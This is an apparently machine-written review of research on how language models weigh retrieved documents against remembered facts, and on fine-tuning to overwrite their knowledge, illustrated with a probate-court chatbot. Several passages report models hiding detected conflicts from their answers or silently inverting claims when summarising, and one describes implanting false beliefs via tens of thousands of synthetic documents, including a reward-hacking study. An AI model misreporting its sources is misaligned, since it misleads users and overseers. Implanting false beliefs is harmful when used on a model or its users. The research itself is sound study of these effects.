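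Models also followed a document less often when its answer was further from their own. The reference page for olanzapine, a psychiatric drug, gave 30 mg as the maximum daily dose for agitation, while GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. GPT-4o accepted both the true page and a version altered to 45 mg, but when the dose was changed to 3, 12 or 300 mg, it answered 20 mg again. This helps when a page has a misplaced decimal point. But a model cannot tell an unlikely error from an unusual rule, so it might also resist a correct page about a state whose waiting period differs greatly from other states'.

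GPT-4 also followed the documents more often with a strict prompt to rely only on them than with a loose prompt to use its judgement.

The models sometimes answered wrongly even when given the correct document, and the medical questions were among the hardest. With the true page in the context, GPT-4o was correct on 99.0% of questions about names and 97.1% of those about news, but only 86.3% of those about drug doses. Llama 3 scored 59.8% on doses. Adding four related documents lowered Claude Opus's score on doses from 82.7% to 71.9%. Drug pages tend to list several doses for different patients and conditions, which may explain some of these errors, and legal pages have the same structure.

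### What newer models do

Jeripity Venkata also reports overall rates for newer models, using 450 questions from PopQA. The contradicting sentence came either directly before the question or after the model had answered from memory, in which case the user introduced it as a new source that disagreed.

| Model | Followed a lone document | Followed it after answering from memory | Same, for the best-known third of subjects |
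| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 53.8% |

The models' own answers were correct on only 40% to 62% of these questions, so many of the priors were weak. Weak priors can't fully explain the first column, though, because Claude and GPT-5.5 also followed a lone document 98.7% of the time on the best-known subjects. The drop in the second column may come from the model's earlier answer, which remained in the conversation, but the user also told the models that the new source disagreed, which could have made them more cautious.

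A further test with 100 of the questions changed only the instruction. When told to answer from the document alone, all five models followed the false sentence almost every time. When told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed the sentence in 6.1% of cases and Claude in 7.6%, but DeepSeek still did so in 70.8%. So a probate chatbot told to answer only from its documents, and given one clear sentence on the point, should almost never answer "30 days" when the page gives 45.

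Jeripity Venkata uses these conditions to reconcile the earlier studies. Longpre and Xie both tested documents on their own, but Longpre's swapped names made the passages contradict themselves, while Xie's fluent passages were consistent. When Xie found that models kept to their remembered answers, a second passage had put that answer into the context, much as the model's own earlier answer did in the new experiment. Memory again matters little when many passages all contain the same answer. A task that specifies which source to use can override all of these effects.

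The account fits the results, and part of it has direct support. Xie and colleagues tested both swapped names and fluent passages on the same models, which rules out the explanation that newer models were just more likely to follow supplied text. The 2026 experiment provides no evidence on this point because it used only one style of false sentence.

Models can resist altered passages much more than they resist a single sentence. In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash falsify retrieved text for 2,250 questions. Three Claude models still gave the true answer in 76.0% to 79.4% of cases, and Gemini did so in 63.0%. This may be partly because the altered passages still contained clues, or because Gemini's falsehoods were less likely to mislead models from another company. The researchers note that a correct answer does not show which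 source produced it. The model may have detected the conflict, ignored the passage or used something else in the text. In a harsher test, the researchers supplied common misconceptions as the retrieved text, and accuracy fell to 15.0%.

Professional questions are closer to the work of a specialised assistant. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) started from 150 exam questions in health, psychology and economics. It kept the 86 that all five models tested, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, answered correctly at least 80% of the time. Another model then wrote a document arguing for a plausible wrong option. The five models chose the document's answer most of the time, and only about a third of responses mentioned any conflict.

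The exception was a set of questions Luo and colleagues took from FaithEval, a 2025 benchmark with passages that contradict common knowledge. The models rejected most of those passages, which suggests that their response to obvious falsehoods is a poor guide to their response to subtle ones. When the researchers switched from multiple-choice questions to practical writing tasks, the models flagged a problem in nearly every case with the least plausible documents, but in only about a quarter of cases with the most plausible. Gemini and two models with public weights often noted the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the answer. A hospital could not count on these models to warn it of an error in a guideline in its corpus.

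The phrasing of a claim also affects whether a model accepts it. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) generated about 66,000 false statements, such as "London is the capital of France", in 19 styles and tested them on models with 1 to 30 billion weights. On average, the models accepted a statement more often when it was formal, cited an authority or took the form of a command ("Remember that ..."). They accepted it less often when it contained a word such as "might" or reported somebody's belief. In two of the three model families, larger models tended to accept fewer of the statements. Official texts are formal and authoritative, which should make models more likely to accept them. However, self-help pages also contain many cautious phrases, and models could be less likely to accept "the wait may be 45 days" than "the wait is 45 days". This is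 a guess, because the study tested single sentences rather than retrieved pages.

### When the documents do not contain the answer

In all of these experiments, the supplied text contains a rival answer that the model can copy. A specialised assistant also gets questions that its corpus does not cover, and it must decline to answer them to stay faithful to that corpus. Joren and colleagues showed that models decline less often when given passages, even if the passages lack the information needed to answer. Their test does not establish whether the resulting answers came from memory or from misreading the text.

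Irrelevant text often led older models to abandon answers they had in memory. Xie and colleagues gave ChatGPT a single irrelevant passage with questions it had previously answered from memory. It gave its remembered answer in 9.8% of cases, took an answer from the passage in 18.2%, and chose "uncertain" in 72.0%. Llama2-7B took its answer from the passage 92.4% of the time. Jeripity Venkata cites a 2024 study in which six models disregarded a remembered answer in over 60% of cases when unrelated text came before the question. Relevant text that lacks the needed information seems to have a different effect.

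*Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) introduces a benchmark called GRACE to separate these cases. It supplies facts from Wikidata, each linking two things, such as Richard Dawkins and his doctoral adviser, Niko Tinbergen. Every question comes with four versions of the facts. One is correct, one lacks a fact needed for the answer, one replaces the right answer with a wrong one, and one contains both answers. Because the question stays the same, any change in the result comes from the supplied facts.

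The researchers told one version of each model to use only these facts and to reply "INSUFFICIENT" if they did not contain the answer. Answers are judged against the real world, and the score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Declining to answer counts as zero.

| Facts supplied | Qwen3.5 (35 billion weights) | Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) |
| --- | --- | --- |
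| Correct | 71.1 | 53.3 |
| Needed fact missing | 35.0 | 23.3 |
| Wrong answer in place of the right one | −66.7 | −18.5 |
| Right and wrong answers together | 42.7 | 38.7 |

A model that obeyed the instruction perfectly would decline every time and score 0 in the second row. Qwen scored 35.0. Because the score is correct answers minus wrong ones, at least 35% of Qwen's replies must have been correct answers to questions it could no longer answer from the facts alone. For Llama, the minimum is 23.3%. The removed fact was often only one link in a chain, so the models may have guessed some of these answers from names that remained among the facts, but they clearly did not stay within the documents.

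The strict instruction made surprisingly little difference. When the researchers also let the models use their own knowledge, Qwen's score with a missing fact was 37.3, only 2.3 points higher than under the ban. Llama's rose more, from 23.3 to 31.7. These are net scores, so they could hide larger changes in the numbers of right and wrong answers, but they provide no evidence that Qwen stopped filling gaps when told to.

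Models allowed to use their own knowledge usually filled in a missing fact but rarely overrode a wrong one. This comparison covers only the questions that each model had answered correctly with no facts supplied. When the needed fact was missing, Qwen answered 66.2% of these questions correctly. When a wrong fact replaced it, Qwen answered 8.2% correctly and 72.4% incorrectly. Llama's share of correct answers fell from 68.3% to 12.0%, mostly because it declined to answer.

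For an institution with a sound corpus, this suggests that leaving a fact out is riskier than contradicting what the model learned in training. A page that states a 45-day waiting period will probably prevent the model from answering 30 days. But if the page explains the affidavit and omits the waiting period, the model may supply "30 days" from its training, and nothing in the context will correct it.

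### Small rates in long answers

Most experiments score one short answer at a time. An assistant that explains how to settle an estate may make 20 separate claims about deadlines, forms, fees and exceptions, and any of them could come from the model's memory instead of the supplied documents.

Suppose that the court's pages cover all 20 claims, that the model's prior differs from the pages on 10 of them, and that it keeps its prior in 4% of such cases, roughly the *ClashEval* rate for Claude Opus and GPT-4o. If the 10 cases are independent, the probability that the page prevails every time is:

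0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.665

The answer therefore has about a 33.5% chance of containing at least one claim that overrides the page. That chance would be 9.6% if the rate per claim were 1%, and 65.1% if it were 10%.

The overrides are probably not independent. A model that has learned another state's small-estate rules may get the waiting period, the value limit and the form wrong together. It may also build on its own mistake, since a 30-day deadline in the first paragraph makes a matching calendar date likely in the third. If overrides always occurred together, 4% of answers would contain 10 each, while if they never did, 40% would contain exactly one. The average would be 0.4 overrides per answer however they were grouped. An audit that counts wrong claims can therefore give a very different impression of the same assistant from one that counts answers with any wrong claim.

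Gap-filling would add to this total, because the calculation covers only claims on which the pages give an answer. The GRACE results suggest that the rate is much higher where the pages give none.

### From quiz questions to law and doctrine

Quiz questions suit these experiments because each has one short answer that a program can check. Researchers can change that answer in the supplied document, hold everything else constant and see whether the model used the document or its memory. The results are therefore good evidence about what makes a model more likely to rely on memory. A passage that supports the remembered answer, a well-known subject and an earlier answer in the same conversation all have this effect.

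These experiments are much weaker evidence about how often a legal or religious assistant will go wrong. Researchers create far more conflicts than real users would meet, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge this about their own data. Jeripity Venkata also cites work in which findings from artificial conflicts did not reliably hold for real retrieved documents.

It's unclear whether the model would follow the page or its memory. A small state's probate code is obscure, and models readily follow a supplied document over their memory of obscure facts, so the answer should usually match the page. But a 30-day wait that appears in many other states' materials may behave more like a famous fact, and the model may repeat it even though it belongs to the wrong state.

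The scoring also leaves out much of what matters in law. An assistant that answers "45 days" but omits the $40,000 limit would pass a test that checks for the number of days, yet it would mislead a user with a larger estate. Such a test would also miss an assistant that quotes a church's text accurately but explains one of its terms in another denomination's sense. Quiz questions are mostly neutral, so they cannot show whether a model treats a source differently when the source conflicts with values the model acquired in training.

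A model's resistance to supplied documents can be useful. In May 2024, Google's search assistant told users to put glue in pizza sauce and to eat a rock a day. Pham Van and Tran note that both answers were faithful to retrieved pages, one a forum joke and the other a satirical article. A model that relied more on its memory would have done better. A hospital might also want its assistant to question a document that gives a dose of 300 mg when the usual maximum is 30 mg.

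Whether a model should trust its memory over a supplied document depends on how reliable each is. Suppose the court's pages are right on 98% of 1,000 questions and the general model is right on 60%, with independent errors. The pages will be right and the model wrong on 392 questions (980 × 0.4), while the model will be right and the pages wrong on 12 (20 × 0.6). When only one is right, it is therefore about 33 times as likely to be the page. If the model were right 99% of the time, the counts would be 9.8 and 19.8, and the model would be twice as likely to be the one that is right. Few general models are likely to be that accurate on local rules.

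Pham Van and Tran make the same point about whole systems. Let π be the share of contexts that are right. The score S of any fixed rule for handling conflicts is then a straight line between its score when all contexts are right, S(1), and its score when all are wrong, S(0):

S(π) = π × S(1) + (1 − π) × S(0)

When instructed to use only the supplied facts, Qwen scores 71.1 if all the documents are right (π = 1) and −66.7 if all are wrong (π = 0). Astute RAG, a method that draws first on the model's own knowledge, scores 40.1 and −8.4. The lines cross at about π = 0.65, so following the documents gives the better score whenever more than about 65% of them are right. A well-maintained corpus of approved texts should be well above that.

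The researchers also built a system that weighs the model's knowledge against the documents instead of applying a fixed rule. It has the model write down what it knows, estimates how reliable each note is, and takes into account how often the operator expects the documents to be right. With Qwen, it scored 45.3 across the four GRACE conditions, compared with 29.4 for the best existing method.

The advantage disappeared on a set of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about housing statutes, where the model's own answers were wrong 60% of the time, worse than chance. With Qwen, the new system scored 2.0, while a simple reader with the same documents scored 11.4. The system's score rose to 8.8 when the researchers raised its assumed reliability of the documents to 99%. The model had little knowledge worth adding on these questions, and the system did better as it gave more weight to the statutes.

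## Experiments that try to replace the model's knowledge by fine-tuning

Retrieval doesn't change the general model's memory, so the retrieved document has to override it in every answer. An institution could instead try to change that memory by fine-tuning the model until it gives the approved answer by default. Experiments since 2024 suggest that this can work for a single plausible fact if the model trains on thousands of varied documents about it. Training on a small set of official texts is much less effective, and fine-tuning can also damage the model's other knowledge.

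### What a model loses when it learns new facts

Most of the later work builds on an experiment by Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They first sorted factual questions by how well PaLM 2-S, a pretrained Google model, could already answer them. They gave the model each question with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they recorded one answer generated by always picking the most probable next word, and 16 more generated with some randomness. A fact was "highly known" if the non-random answer was right every time, "maybe known" if it was right only some of the time, "weakly known" if only the random answers were ever right, and "unknown" if no answer was right. About 36% of the facts were unknown.

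The experiment compared copies of the model fine-tuned on question sets of equal size but with different shares of unknown facts, meaning facts the model didn't already know. The copies learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. They did best on separate questions after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when they had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. At that point the unknown facts did no harm, and removing them from the training set made almost no difference. After 50 passes the copies had learned the whole training set, and their answers to other questions had got worse.

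A straight line describes the decline well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and U is the same for unknown facts. If half the training set is known and half unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should score 36.9 + 3.65, or about 40.6%. Learning the unknown half as well should lower its score to about 36.4%. The line accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy. Gekhman and colleagues treat wrong answers on these test questions as hallucinations, because the model has to answer from memory. The scores are low because the test set includes many facts the model never knew. However, the model also lost facts it had known well. When the training set contained only unknown facts, accuracy on highly known ones fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes.

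Fine-tuning on facts the model already answers correctly only some of the time is safer, but it can still make the model less reliable on other facts. *Gradual Learning* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned Qwen2-7B only on such "maybe known" facts, and more than half of them became "highly known". But of the 34,426 facts that were highly known before, 7,144 (about 21%) dropped to a lower category. For a Llama 3 model, about 14% dropped. Some of these drops are due to chance, since facts also change category when someone tests the same model twice.

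Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, studied when fine-tuned models lose their earlier knowledge. They trained small models, with 44 million weights, on biographies of invented people, so they knew exactly what each model could have learned. When they fine-tuned a model on new people, its knowledge of the earlier ones collapsed within a few hundred training steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing old biographies into the new training data helped the model recover but did not prevent the initial collapse. The attention patterns barely changed, and a toy network without attention heads behaved the same way, so Zucchet and colleagues attribute the damage to the feed-forward networks.

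They also found that as soon as a model starts to learn about individuals, it becomes overconfident about people it has never encountered, for example by giving a birthplace for them. Fine-tuning then has to undo that confident guess before the model can learn the right answer. The early collapse suggests that stopping early, as Gekhman and colleagues recommend, may not prevent the damage. But Gekhman and colleagues used a much larger model that had learned from ordinary text, so their results probably apply better to a commercial system.

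In these studies, a fact is "unknown" if the model never gets it right, so the category includes both firm wrong answers and guesses. The probate court's problem is a firm wrong answer. *In Praise of Stubbornness* (Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues, 2025) separated facts that contradict a model's memory from facts that are new to it. The researchers taught 2,000 facts and then 1,000 more to three older models, the largest of which had 6 billion weights. New facts about invented people left most of the earlier ones intact. Under full fine-tuning, contradictory facts took twice as many passes to learn and destroyed much of the earlier knowledge, including unrelated facts. With LoRA, using the same settings for both kinds of fact, the models learned the contradictory ones poorly and their earlier knowledge was still damaged.

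### Why similar facts interfere with each other

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, offer an explanation for these losses and a partial remedy. They fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, mostly the smallest, on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones. Accuracy on highly known facts kept out of training first rose to 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unknown facts. They count as a hallucination any wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning.

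One possible cause of the forgetting is that the model lacks room, so new facts push out old ones. To test this, researchers taught the model which countries invented places were in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random labels, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If room were the problem, both kinds should have done similar harm. With a million new places, accuracy on real places fell by 39 percentage points when the names were realistic, but by no more than 4 when they were random. The researchers also tried partly random names with 10,000 places, and the loss grew steadily as the names became more like real ones, from 2.1 points to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3.

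Their theory treats the model's memory as a grid of numbers that links a representation of each subject, called its key, to an answer. A training step on a new fact changes the scores of possible answers for an old subject by

change in score = effect on that answer × overlap between the two keys

After the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, the score of "Greece" also rises for Milan, because the two keys are similar. A random label has a key unlike Milan's and pushes the score much less. Over M new facts, the total disturbance depends on

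S = M × average squared overlap

The probability of forgetting a fact rises with S and falls with the right answer's original margin over the next-best answer. Doubling the overlap should therefore cause as much forgetting as quadrupling the number of facts. Kaplan and colleagues present this as a qualitative account, which predicts the order of the results better than their exact size.

If they are right, a court's chatbot covers a difficult subject for fine-tuning, because small-estate rules in different states use nearly the same words, as do the different deadlines within one state. Teaching a model the 45-day wait might make it less accurate about the time limit for contesting a will, which the same chatbot may have to explain.

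Their remedy is self-distillation. They save a snapshot of the model after one pass through the known facts, then continue training on the full set with an added penalty:

loss = prediction error + λ × divergence from the snapshot

The divergence is again the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two sets of next-word probabilities, with λ set to 1. The model can learn a new answer, but training penalises every other change in what it would have written. The experiments also included training only some parts of the network.

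| Training method | New facts learned | Old facts still correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward networks only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All weights, with self-distillation | within 1.5 points of ordinary training | about 91% |

Training only the attention weights would suit an institution that wants to change how the chatbot writes and leaves the facts to retrieval, while self-distillation suits one that wants to add facts. Self-distillation also helped with 15,000 ordinary instruction-and-response examples, raising factual accuracy from 82.0% to 85.2%, whereas normal training lowered it to 79.5%. However, the penalty keeps a model close to its earlier answers, and some of those are wrong. It might preserve a firm error, such as the 30 days, as well as it preserves the location of Milan. The experiment cannot show whether it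 does, because its unknown facts again mix firm errors with guesses.

### Forty thousand documents about one false fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, made a much more determined attempt to overwrite a model's knowledge. Their method, synthetic document fine-tuning, begins with a several-paragraph description of a world in which a false statement is true. A language model then proposes kinds of document that might exist in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and writes and revises 40,000 such documents. At about 500 tokens each, the documents total 20 million tokens for a single false statement and cost roughly $80.

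The researchers mixed these synthetic documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and put a short tag at the start of each synthetic document. Without those two steps, the model kept bringing up the false fact in answers to unrelated questions. They used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 3.3 70B, which had already been post-trained, and in the main experiments they implanted one fact at a time. The 24 false facts fell into four classes.

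| Class | Example | What the model already had |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts it |
| Before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Some reports that contradict it |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that contradicts it |
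| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Basic science that contradicts it |

For comparison, they had a language model write 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact and kept the best. They also tried AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights directly, but it performed poorly throughout.

Some tests measured whether the model used the false fact when the task didn't mention it. The researchers taught a model that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F, then asked it to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly its ovens wear out. Both the prompted and the fine-tuned models usually applied the false fact in these tasks. In the practical tasks, the main exception was the egregious facts.

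The researchers also challenged the prompted and fine-tuned models on the false facts. They told each model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense, asked it to find the error in a passage containing the false fact, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the fact over four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the false fact, while fine-tuned models mostly kept to it, except for some egregious facts, and often defended it with supporting details from the synthetic documents. Extra reasoning made little difference. A fine-tuned Qwen model that reasoned for up to 1,200 tokens noted that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F.

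Slocum and colleagues also tested the models with probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal numbers as it processes a statement to predict whether the statement is true. Probes trained on general knowledge classified most of the implanted facts as true and the real facts they replaced as false. The probes gave similar results for the prompted models, so they are a weak test of whether fine-tuning has implanted a fact.

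A stricter test used a smaller Llama model with 20 false and 20 true facts implanted at once, plus 20 facts it had not been trained on. The researchers trained each probe on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the remaining one. The probes detected most of the false facts but missed every one dated after the end of the training data and three of the five dated before it. Even a successful probe doesn't prove that the model rejects a fact, because the probe could be responding to the synthetic documents' wording, which included more expressions of surprise than ordinary web text.

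### Why plausible facts took hold and basic science did not

The best predictor of success was the model's prior, which Slocum and colleagues measured before training as the probability the model gave to the false answer on multiple-choice questions. This probability alone explained around 60% of the variation between facts on most tests. Fine-tuning had little to overcome for facts dated after the training data ends. The researchers had picked surprising events, such as the fall of the Assad regime, so the original model often already gave the false version a higher probability.

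Another likely reason is that much more depends on some facts than on others. A golfer's decision in 2022 appears in a limited number of news reports, and little else in the model's training text would have to change if it had gone the other way. With gravity, doubling the distance between two objects cuts the force to a quarter under the real, inverse-square law, but would cut it to an eighth under an inverse-cube law. Orbits, satellites and the length of a year all depend on which law is right, and the pretraining text covers them in countless places. Fine-tuning on forty thousand documents can change the formula a model writes down, but it is unlikely to change everything the model learned from that text.

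The gravity model, fine-tuned on a false inverse-cube law, used that law when it solved physics problems. But when the researchers gave it a text containing the law and asked what was wrong with the text, it correctly identified the law as false. Fine-tuning had added a new answer without removing the old one, and the form of the question determined which one the model gave. A specialised chatbot might likewise apply the court's rule when a user asks for a deadline, but fall back on the rule it learned from the web when the user asks whether the court's page can be right.

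This makes it hard to know whether an overwrite has worked. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that a model trained this way may be playing a role, or may believe the fact only in some contexts, and that checking this is no easier than checking any other belief. Some of the features that helped the strict probe recognise implanted facts also respond to hypothetical scenarios, so the model may partly represent these facts as suppositions.

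Sutradhar and Roger found that models fine-tuned on documents about one false fact kept to it more reliably than prompted models did when a question assumed the truth. But the fine-tuned models became worse at telling whether things were real or invented, as with the fictional Ondari River. Their scores on standard tests of knowledge, science and mathematics stayed about the same, so an institution that relied on such tests would not have noticed the decline.

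A 45-day waiting period is plausible and obscure, so it should be among the easier facts to implant. A church's teaching that the earth is a few thousand years old would be closer to the gravity case. Religious texts also contain many judgements about what people ought to do, which Slocum and colleagues did not test. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried to implant one such judgement in the same Llama model, using about 56,000 documents and 200 million tokens, ten times as many tokens as in the cake experiment. The documents presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as compatible with good behaviour. This was meant to stop a model that learned to reward hack from misbehaving more widely, but it didn't work.

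### What a small canonical corpus lacks

The number of documents matters as much as the plausibility of the fact. In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, false facts began to take hold somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents per fact, or 1 to 5 million tokens. At that rate, teaching a model 1,000 court rules would take 1 to 5 billion tokens, far more than the court's whole site contains. At the price Slocum and colleagues paid, a language model could write that much for $4,000 to $20,000, but no court could proofread it. True rules that don't conflict with what the model has already learned may need less text.

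Repeating the same documents can partly substitute for having more of them. For the more plausible facts, training many times on a smaller set worked about as well as training once on 40,000 documents. For one egregious fact, cutting the set to 2,000 documents and repeating them reduced how often the model gave the false answer from 80% to 50%. A court has far fewer than 2,000 documents on any one rule.

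Canonical texts also tend to say each thing in one approved wording. When Slocum and colleagues replaced the varied documents with paraphrases of a single description, the model did about as well on direct questions but much worse on tasks that required it to use the fact. A chatbot trained on a few near-identical pages might therefore answer "45 days" when asked about the wait, but still count 30 days when working out a date for a user's letter to the bank. Official standing didn't help either, since the results barely changed when the researchers rewrote the documents to feature famous institutions or none at all. In Du and colleagues' prompt experiments, by contrast, citing an authority made models more likely to accept a claim.

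Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, tried to solve this problem by enlarging the corpus. They started with 265 articles and short books, totalling 1.3 million tokens. In their method, EntiGraph, a language model lists the people, places and concepts in a document, then takes them two or three at a time and writes about how they are related in that document. From the probate page, it might write one text about heirs and affidavits and another about affidavits and the $40,000 limit. GPT-4 Turbo produced 455 million tokens this way, 350 times as many as in the original corpus. The researchers then continued pretraining Llama 3 8B on this text.

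The model answered 4,609 four-option multiple-choice questions without access to the texts. Its accuracy rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. Training on the original 1.3 million tokens left the model slightly worse than before, possibly because so much repetition of a narrow set of texts harmed its general command of English. Paraphrasing the texts many times helped, but further paraphrases soon added little.

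It may seem odd that rewriting a text can teach a model more than the text itself. Yang and colleagues explain it with a simple model in which knowledge consists of links between things. If one sentence links A to B and another links B to C, a model that only memorises will learn those two links but not the one between A and C. A synthetic text about A and C supplies it. After t synthetic texts, the share of links the model knows is roughly

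p + C × (1 − Σ μₖ(1 − aₖ)ᵗ)

Here p is the share of links that appear explicitly in the source, and C is the further share that follows from them. The links in C fall into groups, where group k makes up a fraction μₖ of them and aₖ is the chance that one more text will supply a given link in that group. The sum shrinks as t grows, so knowledge rises quickly, then more slowly, and levels off at p + C, however much the source is rewritten. If the court's pages don't include what to bring to the bank, the enlarged corpus won't either, and the model will still answer from its prior.

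EntiGraph also brings a general model back into the process. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the training text with the source in its context, so it could have introduced errors from its own memory. Yang and colleagues recognise this danger and guard against it by tying each text to its source. A court using the method would still risk a mistaken "30 days" appearing in some of the synthetic pages and being used to train the new model.

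Retrieval did slightly better than further training, with less work. The original Llama model scored 60.4% when a search supplied passages from the texts, and the further-trained model scored 62.6% with the same search. GPT-4 scored 86.1% when given the right document. On this evidence, an institution would gain more from a stronger general model with good retrieval than from training a weak one on its own texts.

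### Specialised models against the models they came from

Controlled experiments follow one fact at a time. Comparing a specialised model with the general model beneath it shows whether domain training helps overall, but rarely shows where the remaining errors come from.

In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, Porwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights on 1,260 questions and answers about a software library called Lamini. The model correctly answered about 82% of test questions that closely resembled the training questions. Nearly half of those correct answers contained extra details, and the answers were almost twice as long as the reference answers. The researchers attribute the extra details, a form of gap-filling, to pretraining, but they did not trace them to their source.

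The researchers tested whether the model had learned anything new, using 39 names of functions and settings specific to the library. They put each name through up to four tests, stopping at the first failure. The model had to describe what the name referred to, then produce the name from a description, then pick it out from similar names, and finally compare it with an equivalent in another product. Of the 39 names, 23 passed the first test, 9 the second, 1 the third and none the fourth.

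The fine-tuned model described 20 of the 23 names with guessable meanings well, such as "cancel_job", but only 3 of the other 16. It seems to have worked out many answers from ordinary English rather than from the training examples. A legal chatbot that did this would give the everyday meaning of "personal property". The study shows that this model, which was old and small, learned little from fine-tuning. It doesn't show whether fine-tuning made the model better or worse, because it didn't report how the untuned version would have scored.

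In medicine, results from newer comparisons are mixed. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports relative gains of about 17% for MedGemma-4B and 20% for BioMed-R1-8B over their base models. But Qwen3-8B, a general model with no medical fine-tuning, had the best average in the same comparison. *MMBU* (2026), which tests models on medical images, compared six medical models with general ones across eight areas. MedGemma and OctoMed improved in several areas, while Lingshu-32B did worse than its general counterpart in most.

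*Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) found a larger loss. MediChat-LLaMA 3 scored 0.59 on a set of diagnosis questions, against 0.80 for the general Llama 3.1 8B. The paper suggests that medical fine-tuning erased some broader reasoning ability. The general model is a later version than the Llama 3 in the medical model's name, so the gap probably overstates the damage. Both kinds of model were overconfident, and medical training did not reliably correct that.

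Some of the gains may reflect a change in language style more than new knowledge. *What Does Neuro Mean to Cardio?* (2025) fine-tuned copies of a Llama model, each on questions from one of six medical specialties. Training on any one specialty raised the probability of vocabulary from all six by similar amounts, while training on social science questions did not. The models had apparently shifted towards medical language in general, which would help on a medical exam without teaching them much about their specialty.

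Of the medical studies, *MedMeta* (2026) is the most relevant to a chatbot with retrieval. Models in the study wrote the conclusions of meta-analyses, which combine the results of many clinical studies. When the models worked from memory, automated judges rated the conclusions of MedGemma, a medically trained version of the general model Gemma, significantly higher than Gemma's. When the models received source documents, neither experts nor automated judges found a significant difference between the two.

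The clearest gains come from a much larger effort in law. The publisher Thomson Reuters further trained all the weights of Qwen3.5-397B, a Chinese model with public weights, on legal, tax and news material as well as general tasks. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reports the company's own results for the new model and its base.

| Test | Base model | Thomson |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of ten legal tests | 73.3 | 78.4 |
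| Long legal tasks (Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark) | 70.6 | 85.7 |
| Average of tax tests | 81.9 | 85.1 |
| Factuality | 76.2 | 73.7 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 |

All ten legal scores rose, with the biggest improvement on long, multi-step tasks. The fall in factuality is consistent with the findings of Gekhman and colleagues, but a smaller Thomson model gained 2.3 points on the same measure, so the training does not always cause a fall. The final training run cost less than $450,000, but the whole project cost about $40 million, which few courts or churches could afford. The company also trained the model on its own written principles. The model's score for political neutrality rose from 51.5 to 97.3, a far larger change than any in its legal knowledge.

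## Tests of inherited values, biases and character

Thomson Reuters trained a model on its own principles, but few institutions do this. Most specialised chatbots keep the values and habits that the general model acquired in the vendor's training. These can change how a chatbot reports an approved text, even when the text is in its context and easy to understand.

### Summaries that alter the claim

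Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, tested whether models report a document less faithfully when its claim contradicts what they learned in training. They built 940 pairs of documents that differ only in the central claim, which models accept in one version and reject in the other. The documents average 264 words and present the claim as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions, so the style gives no reason for doubt. The model has to summarise the document in one sentence, and the truth of the claim should make no difference to the summary.

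A summary counts as faithful if it reports the claim at full strength, with or without a clearly separate note that the claim may be wrong. Weakening "confirmed" to "alleged" is a failure, and so is refusing the task or treating the document as satire. The most serious failure is silent inversion, where the summary attributes the opposite claim to the document. If a document reports a study confirming that 2 + 2 = 5, for example, the summary might describe a study confirming that 2 + 2 = 4. The main measure is

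faithfulness gap = % of accepted claims reported faithfully − % of rejected claims reported faithfully

The researchers tested 22 checkpoints (saved copies of models, some from different stages of training) from eight model families. All of them summarised documents faithfully more often when the claims were accepted than when they were rejected, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, faithfully summarising 99.0% of the documents with accepted claims and 66.7% of those with rejected ones. The same model followed a lone false sentence 99.1% of the time in Jeripity Venkata's test of neutral facts. The tasks differ, but a good score on neutral facts doesn't guarantee faithful reporting of other material.

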